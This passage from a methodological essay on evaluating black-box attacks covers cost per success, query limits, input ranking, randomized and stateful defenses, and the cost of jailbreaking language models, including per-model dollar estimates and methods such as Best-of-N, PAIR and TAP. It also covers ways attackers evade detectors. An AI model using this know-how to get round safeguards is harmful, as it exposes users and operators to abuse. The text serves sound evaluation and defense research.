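The formula counts B queries for each failure, and an attacker can choose a smaller B. The next table gives the cost per success in the ten-input example when every run stops at the limit shown.

| Limit per run | Attack A: successes | Attack A: cost per success | Attack B: successes | Attack B: cost per success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 0 | – |
| 30 | 2 | 145 | 0 | – |
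| 40 | 3 | 123 | 1 | 400 |
| 80 | 3 | 217 | 3 | 247 |
| 110 | 4 | 215 | 3 | 317 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1,550 | 6 | 930 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 15,050 | 9 | 2,453 |

Attack A uses the fewest queries per success, about 123, with a limit of 40 queries per input. Raising the limit to 110 would break one more input, but it would take another 70 queries on each of the seven unbroken inputs, or 490 queries for that one success. Attack B's best limit is 80. With each attack at its own best limit, Attack A uses half as many queries per success as Attack B, although it uses six times as many when the limit is 10,000.

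The usual way to find the best limit is to keep raising it as long as the next success takes fewer additional queries than the current average per success. This can stop too soon if an attack's success curve stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply, so calculating the query cost per success at every limit is safer. An attacker has to choose the limit before seeing the results, so they have to estimate it from other inputs. A low limit also uses up inputs quickly. At 40 queries per run, Attack A needs about ten pictures for every three successes.

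NO SWITCH shows how large the effect can be in published results. Half of its 256 successes came within the median of 35 queries. With a limit of 35, it would have used at most 35,000 queries on the 1,000 pictures and broken at least 128 of them, which is no more than about 273 queries per success instead of 29,500. That is less than the 718 for Square Attack at the full limit. By the same reasoning, a limit of 187 queries would reduce Square Attack's figure to 380 or fewer, if it behaved as it does in a long run. These bounds are too loose to show which attack would need fewer queries per success.

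Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that expected running time can depend heavily on when a program stops. They consider this a flaw if the stopping rule is incidental, but a merit if deciding when to stop is part of the program's job. They also warn that a limit imposed only for the benchmark tends to make the result too pessimistic when fewer than half the runs succeed, as happened with NO SWITCH.

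*Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) describes an alternative measure, SP1, which removes the limit from the formula by assuming that a failed run takes as many queries as a successful one. The cost per success is then m/s, or about 1,560 queries for NO SWITCH and 575 for Square Attack. That assumption doesn't hold here, because every failed run in that experiment used 10,000 queries. It is better to report the cost per success together with its limit, ideally at several limits.

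### Attackers who start with the easiest inputs

An attacker who can tell in advance which inputs are easy can attack those first. In a 2018 conference poster, *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, Suya, Evans and Tian studied attackers who want a batch of adversarial examples and don't mind which images they come from. One of their examples is insurance fraud with altered medical images, where each success earns money and each query risks detection.

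In one comparison, two score-based attacks were run on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures of cats to get the label "ship." The older attack, ZOO, used 256 queries per step and succeeded on every picture, with a mean of 32,590 queries. AutoZOOM used two queries per step and averaged 4,263 per run, but about 180 of its runs stopped at the limit of 10,000 queries without succeeding. These failed runs used about 1.8 million of AutoZOOM's 2.1 million queries. Its 320 or so successful runs therefore averaged only about 1,000 queries, while its cost per success, which includes the queries from failed runs, was roughly 6,700.

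The researchers then ranked the pictures by the probability that the model gave to "ship" before any attack. Attacking the first 50 of the 500 pictures in this order took 3.7% as many queries as attacking 50 chosen at random. It took only 1.5 times as many as attacking the best possible 50, which an attacker could not identify without knowing every query count beforehand.

In the larger 2019 study, Suya and colleagues combined this ranking with a better starting point. Their hybrid attack first alters each picture so that it fools models the attacker owns, then sends the result to the target. If it fools the target too, the attack succeeds with one query. If not, AutoZOOM or NES continues from the altered picture instead of the original. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this cut AutoZOOM's queries per success from 1,203 to 276.

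To collect a batch, the hybrid attacker first tries the pictures that needed the fewest steps to fool the attacker's own models, sending one query for each. If these don't yield enough successes, the attacker ranks the remaining pictures by how close the target's scores were to the desired result and runs AutoZOOM on the closest first. For plain AutoZOOM, the ranking uses only the target's scores on the original pictures. The next table gives the total queries needed for a batch. "Best order" again assumes the attacker knows every query count beforehand.

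| Target | Attack | Successes wanted | Best order | Ranked order | Random order |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | AutoZOOM | 10 of 1,000 | 34 | 1,070 | 25,005 |
| | | 100 of 1,000 | 2,002 | 3,502 | 261,883 |
| | Hybrid | 10 of 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 24,054 |
| | | 100 of 1,000 | 108 | 826 | 251,917 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 1 of 100 | 7,492 | 32,490 | 22,178 |
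| | | 10 of 100 | 114,832 | 257,594 | 421,365 |
| | Hybrid | 1 of 100 | 1 | 28 | 15,046 |
| | | 10 of 100 | 34,949 | 78,844 | 285,855 |

On the CIFAR-10 model, AutoZOOM uses 2,632 queries per success over the whole test set. An attacker who wants 100 successes and ranks the pictures first uses about 35 queries per success, 75 times fewer. Getting ten successes this way takes 1,070 queries in total, presumably nearly all of them used to score each of the 1,000 pictures once.

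Ranking helped plain AutoZOOM much less on ImageNet. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet models fit natural photographs so closely that their scores on unaltered pictures are a poor guide to how many queries an attack will need. For a single success, the table probably understates the random-order figure, which makes ranked order look worse than random order. Every random-order figure in the table equals (n − 0.5) times the queries per success, where n is the number of successes wanted. (For ten successes on CIFAR-10, 9.5 × 2,632 is 25,004.) Subtracting 0.5 hardly matters for 100 successes, but it halves the figure for one. AutoZOOM needed 44,354 queries per success on ImageNet, so ranking probably saved about a quarter of the queries for a single success.

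The same paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries for ImageNet, which can't be right, because NES succeeded on every image there with a mean of 18,797 queries. The limit may have applied to iterations instead.

An average is of little use to an attacker who must break one given picture, such as the photograph on a particular document. That picture may break after 30 queries or never. The success curve gives the odds for each budget, if the picture resembles those in the test set. The cost per success is the right forecast for an attacker who takes any picture that comes along. An attacker who can rank a large pool of pictures will usually need fewer queries per success, sometimes far fewer. Both that attacker and a model operator worried about such an attack should look at the lowest query counts rather than the mean.

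### Partial guessing metrics for passwords

Password researchers faced the same problem earlier, because people who steal accounts also tend to give up on the hard ones. *The science of guessing*, Bonneau's 2012 study of almost 70 million Yahoo passwords, begins with the traditional measure, "guesswork," which is the mean number of guesses needed to find a password when the attacker tries the most popular ones first. A few very strong passwords can make this measure meaningless. Among some 32 million passwords leaked from the gaming site RockYou, a little over 20 appeared to be random 128-bit strings. Those alone raised the mean to at least 2^106 guesses, although most of the passwords were far weaker.

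Bonneau's alternatives, called partial guessing metrics, describe an attacker who is content with a fraction of the accounts. All of them have a counterpart in the measures for black-box attacks:

| Metric | Definition | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| β-success-rate | Share of accounts broken within β guesses each | Success rate at budget β |
| α-work-factor (μ) | Guesses allowed per account to break a share α | Quantile of the success curve |
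| α-guesswork (G) | Mean guesses per account when the attacker stops at μ | Capped mean with limit μ |
| G/α | Guesses per broken account | Cost per success |

If λ is the share of accounts that break within μ guesses, and pᵢ is the share of users with the i-th most popular password, then

G = (1 − λ) × μ + Σ pᵢ × i, with the sum running from i = 1 to μ.

The first term charges μ guesses for each account that survives, just as the capped mean charges B for each failed run.

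For the Yahoo passwords, an attacker who makes ten guesses per account breaks around 1% of accounts, at about 1,000 guesses per success. Bonneau's estimate for an attacker who wants half the accounts works out at about 2.4 million guesses per success. Each success rate therefore describes a different kind of attack, and Bonneau recommends plotting the metrics for all of them instead of relying on a single value. The comparison with image attacks is not exact, because Bonneau assumes an ideal attacker who knows how popular every password is. His metrics therefore depend only on the passwords, while the number of queries per success in an image attack also depends on how good the attack is.

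Bonneau's attacker tries the most popular password on every account before moving on to the second. An attacker on an image classifier could similarly advance all the runs together, one query at a time, and stop once enough have succeeded. In the ten-input example, Attack A would reach three successes after 370 queries, the same number as with the best limit of 40. The attacker would not have to know that limit or predict which inputs were easy.

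### Cost per successful jailbreak

Two 2026 studies apply the cost per success to language models. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) present a defense against multi-turn jailbreaks. They train a model to look for signs of manipulation in the conversation so far and to weigh an innocent reading against a hostile one before it replies. They calculate the cost per successful jailbreak by dividing the average effort per harmful request by the success rate. To measure how much harder the defense makes an attacker's job, they divide the cost for the defended model by the cost for the undefended one. On a small Llama model, this ratio ranged from 3.1 to 121.9 across seven attacks.

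Researchers count turns for some attacks and iterations or whole attempts for others. The ratio is convenient because this unit cancels when the numerator and denominator are for the same attack. But a ratio of 6 for one attack and 12 for another doesn't mean that the second attack needs more queries.

Much of the ratio comes from the drop in success rate. Two of the attacks, ActorAttack and FITD, allow at most three attempts per request, so the average effort can rise at most threefold. For ActorAttack, TRACE reduced the success rate from 45.0% to 4.2%, a factor of about 10.7, and the ratio is 11.9. In all seven cases, the lower success rate contributes more to the ratio than the extra effort does.

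The ratio of 121.9 is based on very few successes. It comes from ICON, an attack that wraps a harmful request in an authoritative-looking document and makes up to six attempts. ICON succeeded on 86.7% of 120 requests against the undefended model and on 1.7%, or two requests, against TRACE. Against an earlier training stage of TRACE, ICON succeeded on three requests, and the ratio was 82.9. With two successes out of 120, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.5% to 5.9%. Even if everything else in the calculation were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from about 35 to 440, so the result is good evidence of a large effect but not of a 122-fold one.

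*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July report from the safety organization FAR.AI, reports the cost in dollars. It defines success more strictly, as finding a "universal" jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. The attacker therefore chooses among techniques instead of pictures. The researchers randomly combined known tricks into 1,000 candidates and tested them on four leading models. They spent about $58 for each universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, where they found 63, and about $278 for each on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they found 18.

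Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one. They therefore also estimate the expected spending of someone who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first that works. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The survivors face up to 103 requests in total, enough to be reasonably sure that a technique is reliable. The expected cost is roughly

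price per query × average queries per candidate × candidates tried before one passes.

The early test has the same effect as a low query limit in an image attack. For chemistry, it reduces the estimate for Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from about $3,300 to $307. A single test request is enough for most of the saving. Across five fields, it lowers the median cost from about $3,300 to $323 for Gemini and from $925 to $129 for Grok. The absolute costs therefore depend heavily on how sensibly the attacker decides when to give up, although Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting the researchers tried.

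They also raise the estimate when the working candidates are near-duplicates, reasoning that ten versions of one trick are one weakness. This adjustment is debatable, because when someone draws candidates at random from a given pool, the expected length of the search depends on how many candidates work, not on how much they differ. With the adjustment, the estimate partly measures how exposed a model is, rather than only forecasting spending.

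### When there are no successes

If an attack never succeeds, calculating the cost per success means dividing by zero. Hansen and colleagues leave it undefined, because a program that restarts after every failure would never stop. Reporting the total number of queries instead would treat the attack as if it had succeeded once.

An experimenter can still give a lower bound on the average number of queries per success. If none of N independent runs succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence (the rule of three), so the average is at least about a third of all the queries used. An attack that failed on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures at 10,000 queries each would have used 10 million queries, so a success with the same limit per picture would take at least about 3.3 million on average.

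Timm and colleagues use this method for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on which they found no universal jailbreak in any field. They report the cost as more than $14,200 with 95% confidence, assuming such a jailbreak exists among the kinds they tested. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same entry for biology, where random search also found none. Readers can't use these entries to rank the models, because the true costs could lie anywhere above the bound.

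Very few successes are almost as uninformative as none. Hansen and colleagues note that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15 at the usual 5% level, yet only the first result gives a finite cost per success. A table of costs per success should therefore include the number of successes for each entry.

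## Telling a strong defense from a weak attack

When an attack rarely breaks a defended model, the defense may be strong or the attack may be badly suited to it. Readers can't tell which from one attack's success rate or average query count.

*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* gives results for ten attacks on each of three defenses. All three defenses process the picture before it reaches an ordinary classifier, to try to remove the attacker's changes. JPEG compresses the picture, Feature Distillation uses compression adapted to neural networks, and ComDefend compresses the picture with one network and reconstructs it with another. The attacks ran on TinyImageNet under an ℓ∞ limit, with up to 10,000 queries per picture. The mean query counts include only successful runs.

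| Attack | ComDefend: success | Mean queries | Feature Distillation: success | Mean queries | JPEG: success | Mean queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RGF | 31.3% | 2,446 | 10.2% | 2,433 | 3.2% | 2,552 |
| P-RGF | 37.3% | 1,946 | 25.2% | 1,958 | 10.2% | 2,605 |
| Bandits | 39.6% | 893 | 12.5% | 1,272 | 8.1% | 1,698 |
| PPBA | 18.3% | 528 | 72.9% | 1,942 | 48.0% | 2,387 |
| Parsimonious | 83.9% | 866 | 99.5% | 359 | 96.1% | 410 |
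| SignHunter | 87.6% | 208 | 40.3% | 558 | 99.5% | 260 |
| Square Attack | 36.1% | 57 | 99.5% | 167 | 97.9% | 301 |
| NO SWITCH | 55.9% | 757 | 40.0% | 843 | 45.8% | 634 |
| SWITCH | 92.5% | 365 | 93.2% | 353 | 80.0% | 698 |
| SWITCH-RGF | 74.7% | 1,448 | 69.7% | 1,723 | 43.6% | 2,442 |

A paper that tested JPEG against RGF alone could report that the defense stops 97% of attacks, but SignHunter breaks it on 99.5% of pictures. The defense that looks best also changes with the attack. JPEG looks best against RGF, Feature Distillation against SignHunter, and ComDefend against Square Attack.

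RGF probably fails because it estimates the slope of the model's scores by making tiny changes to the picture, which compression can erase. Parsimonious and Square Attack change pixels by the full amount ε allows, so more of each change survives. The paper suggests "obfuscated gradients" as the cause, meaning that the defense makes the slope useless as a guide without making wrong labels harder to reach. That can't be the whole explanation, because Square Attack does badly against ComDefend, and SignHunter does badly against Feature Distillation.

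### How a better defense can lower the mean

Square Attack's successful runs take a mean of 57 queries against ComDefend and 167 against Feature Distillation. ComDefend looks weaker by this measure, but it stops the attack on 64% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for Feature Distillation. The paper reports capped means only for undefended models, but for these defenses they would be about 6,411 queries for ComDefend and 216 for Feature Distillation.

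The same selection effect arises when comparing two models instead of two attacks. Suppose a defense doubles the queries Attack B needs on the first three inputs of the ten-input example and stops it on the other seven. The three remaining successes take 80, 120 and 160 queries. Every input that Attack B could break is now harder to break, yet its success-only mean falls from 1,342 queries to 120.

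Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) report the same pattern in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* for a defense that adds random noise to every query. They treat a higher failure rate and a higher average query count as signs of a better defense. But for Bandits on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, adding noise raised the failure rate from 41.6% to 81.0% and lowered the success-only mean from 1,092 queries to 448. The capped mean, which counts each failed run as the paper's limit of 10,000 queries, rose from about 4,800 to 8,185.

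A higher success-only mean is evidence for a defense when the success rate hardly changes. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, noise raised the failure rate of NES from 1% to 5% and its success-only mean from 466 queries to 843. By the earlier bound, selection can explain at most about 105 of the 377 extra queries, so the noise did make successful attacks take more queries, though it prevented very few of them.

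### Checks that expose a weak attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, gives the best-known advice on this problem. It includes a long checklist and warns that an ineffective defense could pass every item.

One of its recommendations is to run several attacks and take the best result for each input:

accuracy under attack = (number of inputs on which every attack fails) / N.

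An input counts as safe only if it survives all the attacks. This rules out the conclusion that one defense is better against one attack and a rival is better against another. According to the guide, that conclusion is useless when one of the attacks is weak.

Calculating this figure exactly requires results for each input, but published totals give an upper limit. SWITCH alone succeeded on 92.5% of the images defended by ComDefend, so at most 7.5% survived all ten attacks. For Feature Distillation and JPEG, at most 0.5% survived. None of the three is a strong defense at this ε, even if it looks strong against the weaker attacks.

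The best attack on an undefended model may be a poor test of a defended one. Qin and colleagues tested Parsimonious, which they call ECO, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It succeeded on every image when the classifier was undefended, but once they added noise, it failed on 68.8% of images, while NES failed on only 5%.

The attacks should also work in different ways. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that very similar attacks are unlikely to give very different results, and recommends running any attack with a random starting point several times on each input. A long list of attacks can still leave out the important ones. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke a defense called Sabre after fixing one line of its code. In replies included in the paper, Sabre's authors pointed out that they had used five widely known attacks. But they considered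 attacks without gradients to be outside their threat model, and had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work.

When a paper takes the best of several attacks, it should count the queries from all of them, as with repeated runs of one attack, and plot the combined success rate against that total. The total matters less for ranking two defenses, provided both face the same attacks with the same limits.

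#### Running the attack for longer

An attack that stops too early can make any defense look good. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises plotting success against the number of iterations to check that the curve levels off, and suggests doubling the iterations, which should not raise the success rate. Suya and colleagues note that the advice to run attacks until they converge also applies to black-box attacks. Following it is more demanding there, since some black-box attacks need over 100,000 queries.

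*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applied this test to a defense using AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines white-box attacks with one black-box attack, Square Attack. Doubling the iterations from 100 to 200 raised the success rate by only 0.02%, but the experimenters left Square Attack at its original 5,000 queries to save computing time. The test is therefore good evidence that the white-box attacks had converged, but it provides none about Square Attack.

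If the curve is still climbing at the query limit, the defense has slowed the attack, and the success rate at the limit understates how many inputs the attack will eventually succeed on. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the attack's settings can also cause a plateau, as SimBA's step length does on undefended models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude. A researcher who finds a plateau should try a different step length or a different attack before concluding that the defense caused it.

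#### Comparing with a white-box attack

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box result is a useful reference. Moon and colleagues list one beside the black-box results in their tables.

If a white-box attack breaks 90% of inputs and every black-box attack breaks 5%, adversarial examples exist within ε and the black-box attacks are failing to find them. The defense may still be worth having, because finding them could take more queries than an attacker can make, but only as long as nobody invents a better search. If both kinds of attack break about 40%, the black-box attacks are probably not the weak point. If the black-box attacks do better, something is wrong with the white-box attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats that as strong evidence that the defense is hiding the gradient, and recommends looking at the inputs that only the black-box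 attack broke.

The guide also recommends attacking a similar model without the defense, to check that the attack works. RGF would pass that test, since it succeeded on 85% to 96% of images against three undefended TinyImageNet classifiers. Under the same ℓ∞ limit, it succeeded on only 3.2% against the JPEG defense. Success on an undefended model shows that the attack's code works, but the attack may still be unsuited to the defense.

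### Which runs enter the denominator

The success rate also depends on which inputs the experimenter counts. Suppose a researcher tests an attack on 1,000 pictures, and the target model is protected by a detector that ignores very large files.

- The defended model mislabels 150 pictures before any attack.
- The attack program crashes on 50.
- Another 100 are large files that the detector does not check, and the attack breaks all of them.
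- The other 700 are ordinary runs, and the attack breaks 140.

| Pictures counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary runs only | 140 | 700 | 20.0% |
| Plus the large files | 240 | 800 | 30.0% |
| Plus crashes, as failures | 240 | 850 | 28.2% |
| Plus crashes, as successes | 290 | 850 | 34.1% |
| Plus initial errors as successes, with crashes as failures | 390 | 1,000 | 39.0% |

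The success rate for the same runs ranges from 20% to 39% depending on the choice, which also changes the mean. If the 240 real successes average 1,000 queries, counting the 150 initial errors as successes at zero queries each lowers the success-only mean to 615.

Crashed runs should be repeated. If that is impossible, the paper should report the success rate twice, once counting them all as failures and once counting them all as successes. If the defense is supposed to protect the whole service, the large files belong in the denominator, because an attacker will use whatever the detector doesn't check. A researcher who wants to know only how well the detector works on the files it checks can leave the large files out, but should say so.

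Initial errors should not count as successes, but leaving them out entirely favors a defense that makes the model less accurate. Qin and colleagues evidently left them out of their ImageNet results, because they report a 95.3% failure rate for a model that labels only 58% of unaltered pictures correctly. If initial errors counted as successes, that rate could not exceed 58%. The paper also reports each model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so readers can multiply it by the failure rate to estimate accuracy under attack.

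Accounting for accuracy on unaltered pictures can change how defenses rank. SignHunter failed on 33.2% of pictures against a robust classifier called Feature Denoise and on 31.4% against an ordinary classifier with added noise. But Feature Denoise labels only 54.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 73.0% for the noisy classifier. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated accuracy under SignHunter's attack of 18% for Feature Denoise and 23% for the noisy classifier.

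The figures for ComDefend have a related problem. The experimenters chose test pictures that Inception v3, a different classifier, labels correctly, so the defended model may have mislabeled some of them before any attack. If those pictures counted as successes, they would have raised every attack's success rate. They could then make up at most 18.3% of the test set, which is PPBA's success rate and about half of Square Attack's 36.1%. They would also help explain why Square Attack averaged only 57 queries. Reporting the defended model's accuracy on the same 1,000 unaltered pictures would show how many it mislabeled.

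### Defenses that add randomness

Most attacks assume that the model gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture. The defense that Qin and colleagues studied breaks this assumption. A score-based attacker normally compares the model's output f before and after a test change of size μ in a direction u. With noise of size ν, the attacker instead sees

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are fresh random noise. When ν is much larger than μ, the sign of this difference is mostly chance, and the attacker often keeps a bad change or discards a good one.

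An attacker who knows about the noise can make larger test changes. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) found that even a little noise could neutralize most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues argue that this result overestimates the defense, because in their CIFAR-10 tests NES almost never failed when its changes were as large as the noise (both at 0.01). But larger changes also make the search less accurate, so an attacker can't increase them without limit.

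The attacker can also send each picture M times and average the answers. Averaging reduces the random error by a factor of √M, but each comparison takes M times as many queries. Qin and colleagues tested this with a fixed limit of 10,000 queries and, for NES, also with a limit of 10,000 × M.

| Attack and data set | Query limit | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 69.9% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
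| NES, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 51.6% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| | 10,000 × M | 51.6% | 63.9% | 65.8% |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| | 10,000 × M | 23.8% | 29.5% | 30.9% |

Repetition cut Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1% at the same query limit, so more than half of the apparent protection came from using the standard attack, without repetition. For NES on ImageNet, repetition helps only if the attacker is allowed more queries. Reporting only M = 1, or only one query limit, would have hidden one of these results.

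The size of the test changes may matter even more. NES used changes of 0.001 in this experiment and failed on 34% of CIFAR-10 pictures with up to 100,000 queries. When Qin and colleagues tuned the size and M for each attack in their main comparison, NES failed on 5% at the same noise level, though the classifier may have been different.

#### Lucky successes

When a defense is randomized, a single wrong label may come from the defense's own noise rather than from the attack. Suppose the model mislabels an unaltered picture 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong label in n queries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 queries and over 99.99% for 10,000. An attack that only resent the original picture would therefore almost always be counted as successful within the usual query limit.

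To correct for this, the experimenter can take the final picture from each successful run and send it again, perhaps 100 times, with fresh noise each time. The report can then give the share of tries in which the picture fools the model, or count the run as a success only if that share is more than half. These extra queries are for measurement, so they should not be added to the attack's query count unless the attacker would need them too. Resending each unaltered picture as many times as the attack queries the model would show how many successes come from luck alone.

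Counting lucky successes makes a randomized defense look weaker than it is, and failing to repeat queries makes it look stronger. These errors can offset each other, so a plausible success rate doesn't prove that an experiment avoided both. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests checking for the second error by fixing the noise at one random value and confirming that the attack then works.

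### Defenses that remember earlier queries

Query-based attacks send many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users seldom do. A stateful defense records past queries and acts when a new one is too similar to them. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a well-known example that reduces each picture to 50 short codes, compares them with the codes of earlier pictures, and rejects the query if too many match.

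Some stateful defenses ban the user's account instead of only rejecting the picture. *Blacklight* argues against this because attackers can open new accounts and because a mistaken ban harms an innocent user more than one rejected picture does. The choice affects what a failed run means, since a ban may end the run at the first detection, while rejection lets the attacker keep sending pictures, so the run fails only if too few get through.

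*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) marks a run against Blacklight as failed as soon as Blacklight detects it, and records the number of queries made before detection. Blacklight never detected a randomized version of the paper's own attack, but it detected every run of almost all the rival attacks. This rule treats detection as the end of the attack, as if Blacklight banned accounts. It shows which attacks are stealthy, but it may count as failures some runs that would have succeeded if the attacker had continued.

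In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested Square Attack against QPA, a defense that rejects suspicious queries, and let the attack continue after detection. QPA detected 98.1% of the queries, but the attack still succeeded on 32.5% of the images. If every run had ended at its first detection, the success rate would probably have been close to zero.

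Every submission should count toward the budget, including rejected ones, because the attacker has sent them and may have paid for them. A clear report would give, at each budget, the share of inputs already broken, the share on which the defense has ended the run, and the share still under attack.

#### Success rates of zero

Papers on several stateful defenses have reported that no attack succeeded. *Blacklight* tested 50 pictures per attack on ImageNet and 100 on each smaller data set. By the rule of three, no successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. But the choice of attacks has mattered far more than the sample size.

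Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six common attacks to avoid detection. Against four stateful defenses, including Blacklight, the best success rates rose from near 0% to almost 100% on several data sets, even though the defenses could reject queries or ban accounts throughout. The earlier low rates had measured how poorly standard attacks avoid detection.

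Papers on later defenses claimed that these adapted attacks also had a 0% success rate. Ali and colleagues tested three of these defenses and broke all three to some degree. Against the strongest, AdvQDet, they ran attacks repeatedly from new random starts, with a limit of 700 queries per run, and carried successes forward from one run to the next. They did this on the reasoning that a detector must clear its memory from time to time, after which the attacker can begin again.

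| Runs completed | ε | Pictures broken so far | Maximum queries per picture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 700 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 3,500 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 7,000 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 11,200 |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 15,400 |

The first three rows are points on an ordinary success curve, but the last two are not, because Ali and colleagues raised ε whenever progress stalled. Their headline figure of 75.5% therefore mixes three perturbation limits. AdvQDet tested its defense at ε = 0.05, so the fair figure to compare with its claim is 39%, which is still far from zero.

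How long an attack takes also matters. QPA's designers planned to clear its memory every 24 hours and estimated that an attack would take 333 days, based on an average of 17.8 queries before the first detection. Ali and colleagues kept querying after detection, using a version of Square Attack that adds many squares at once. Their attack succeeded on 67.5% of the images in five runs at ε = 0.05, which takes less than a week at one run per day.

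The choice of ε is just as important for GWAD, another of the three defenses. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, plain Square Attack succeeded on more than 99% of pictures, but only 14.9% met the limit GWAD's designers had used, which caps the ℓ2 norm of the change at a tenth of the picture's own. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01, 63.7% met it, which is enough to refute the original claim.

Ali and colleagues also found some successes that no stateful detector could have prevented. Plain Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of pictures against AdvQDet, all with the first query, when the detector had no earlier query to compare. Excluding these pictures gives a success rate of 0%, which is the figure to use for judging the detector. The rate for judging the service is 4.5%, provided that the first query contained an altered picture and the classifier had labeled the original correctly.

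#### The cost of detection and false alarms

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a query which a security system flags as harmful hurts attackers far more than an ordinary one, since it may get their account suspended. They recommend reporting total queries and flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply their own weights to each.

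A detector could stop every attack by rejecting every query, so a defense must also be tested on ordinary inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that defenses which reject inputs show how their accuracy on ordinary inputs changes with the rejection threshold. For stateful defenses, these inputs must include pictures that resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which Blacklight may wrongly flag as an attack.

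Ali and colleagues measured false alarms for AdvQDet on photographs of German traffic signs. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, it flagged 91% of the signs for a speed limit of 30 and every sign for a limit of 20. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced these rates to 32% and 33%. A success rate for attacks on such a detector means little without the threshold and its false-alarm rate.

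## Counting repeated attempts in attacks on language models

A language model normally chooses each word of its reply partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt. At higher temperatures the reply varies, so an attacker can succeed just by sending the same prompt again. The judge that grades the replies, usually another model, also makes mistakes. One success in many attempts may therefore be due to a real weakness, chance or an error by the judge.

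Three attacks appear in most of the comparisons below. Best-of-N sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works. PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt after each failure, and TAP does the same along several branches at once, dropping the less promising ones. Researchers usually test them on shared lists of harmful requests, such as JailbreakBench and HarmBench, but attacks tested on the same list may still be allowed different numbers of attempts. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 attacks with the same requests and the same judge, but kept each attack's default settings, including its number of attempts.

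### Success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of the first k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. The model is equally vulnerable on each attempt, so the increase comes only from making more of them.

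The formula applies to one request. Putting the average p of a whole test set into it overstates the success rate when some requests are harder than others. The table compares two invented sets with the same average p. In the first, every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt. In the second, half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half never succeed.

| Attempts | All requests at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
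|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 90 | 59.5% | 41.9% |
| 400 | 98.2% | 50.0% |

Early on, the two sets look the same. By 400 attempts, the attack has succeeded on every item in the easy half of the second set, and further attempts add no successes.

Real models show the same pattern. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, repeatedly sent 100 harmful requests to several models without any jailbreak. Within 5 attempts, the older model Vicuna had answered 58% of them and GPT-4o 7%. If, for a given model, every request had the same chance of being answered on each attempt, those figures would imply success rates of 93% for Vicuna at 15 attempts and 69% for GPT-4o at 80. The actual rates were 83% for Vicuna and 11% for GPT-4o, which kept refusing most of the requests it had refused at first.

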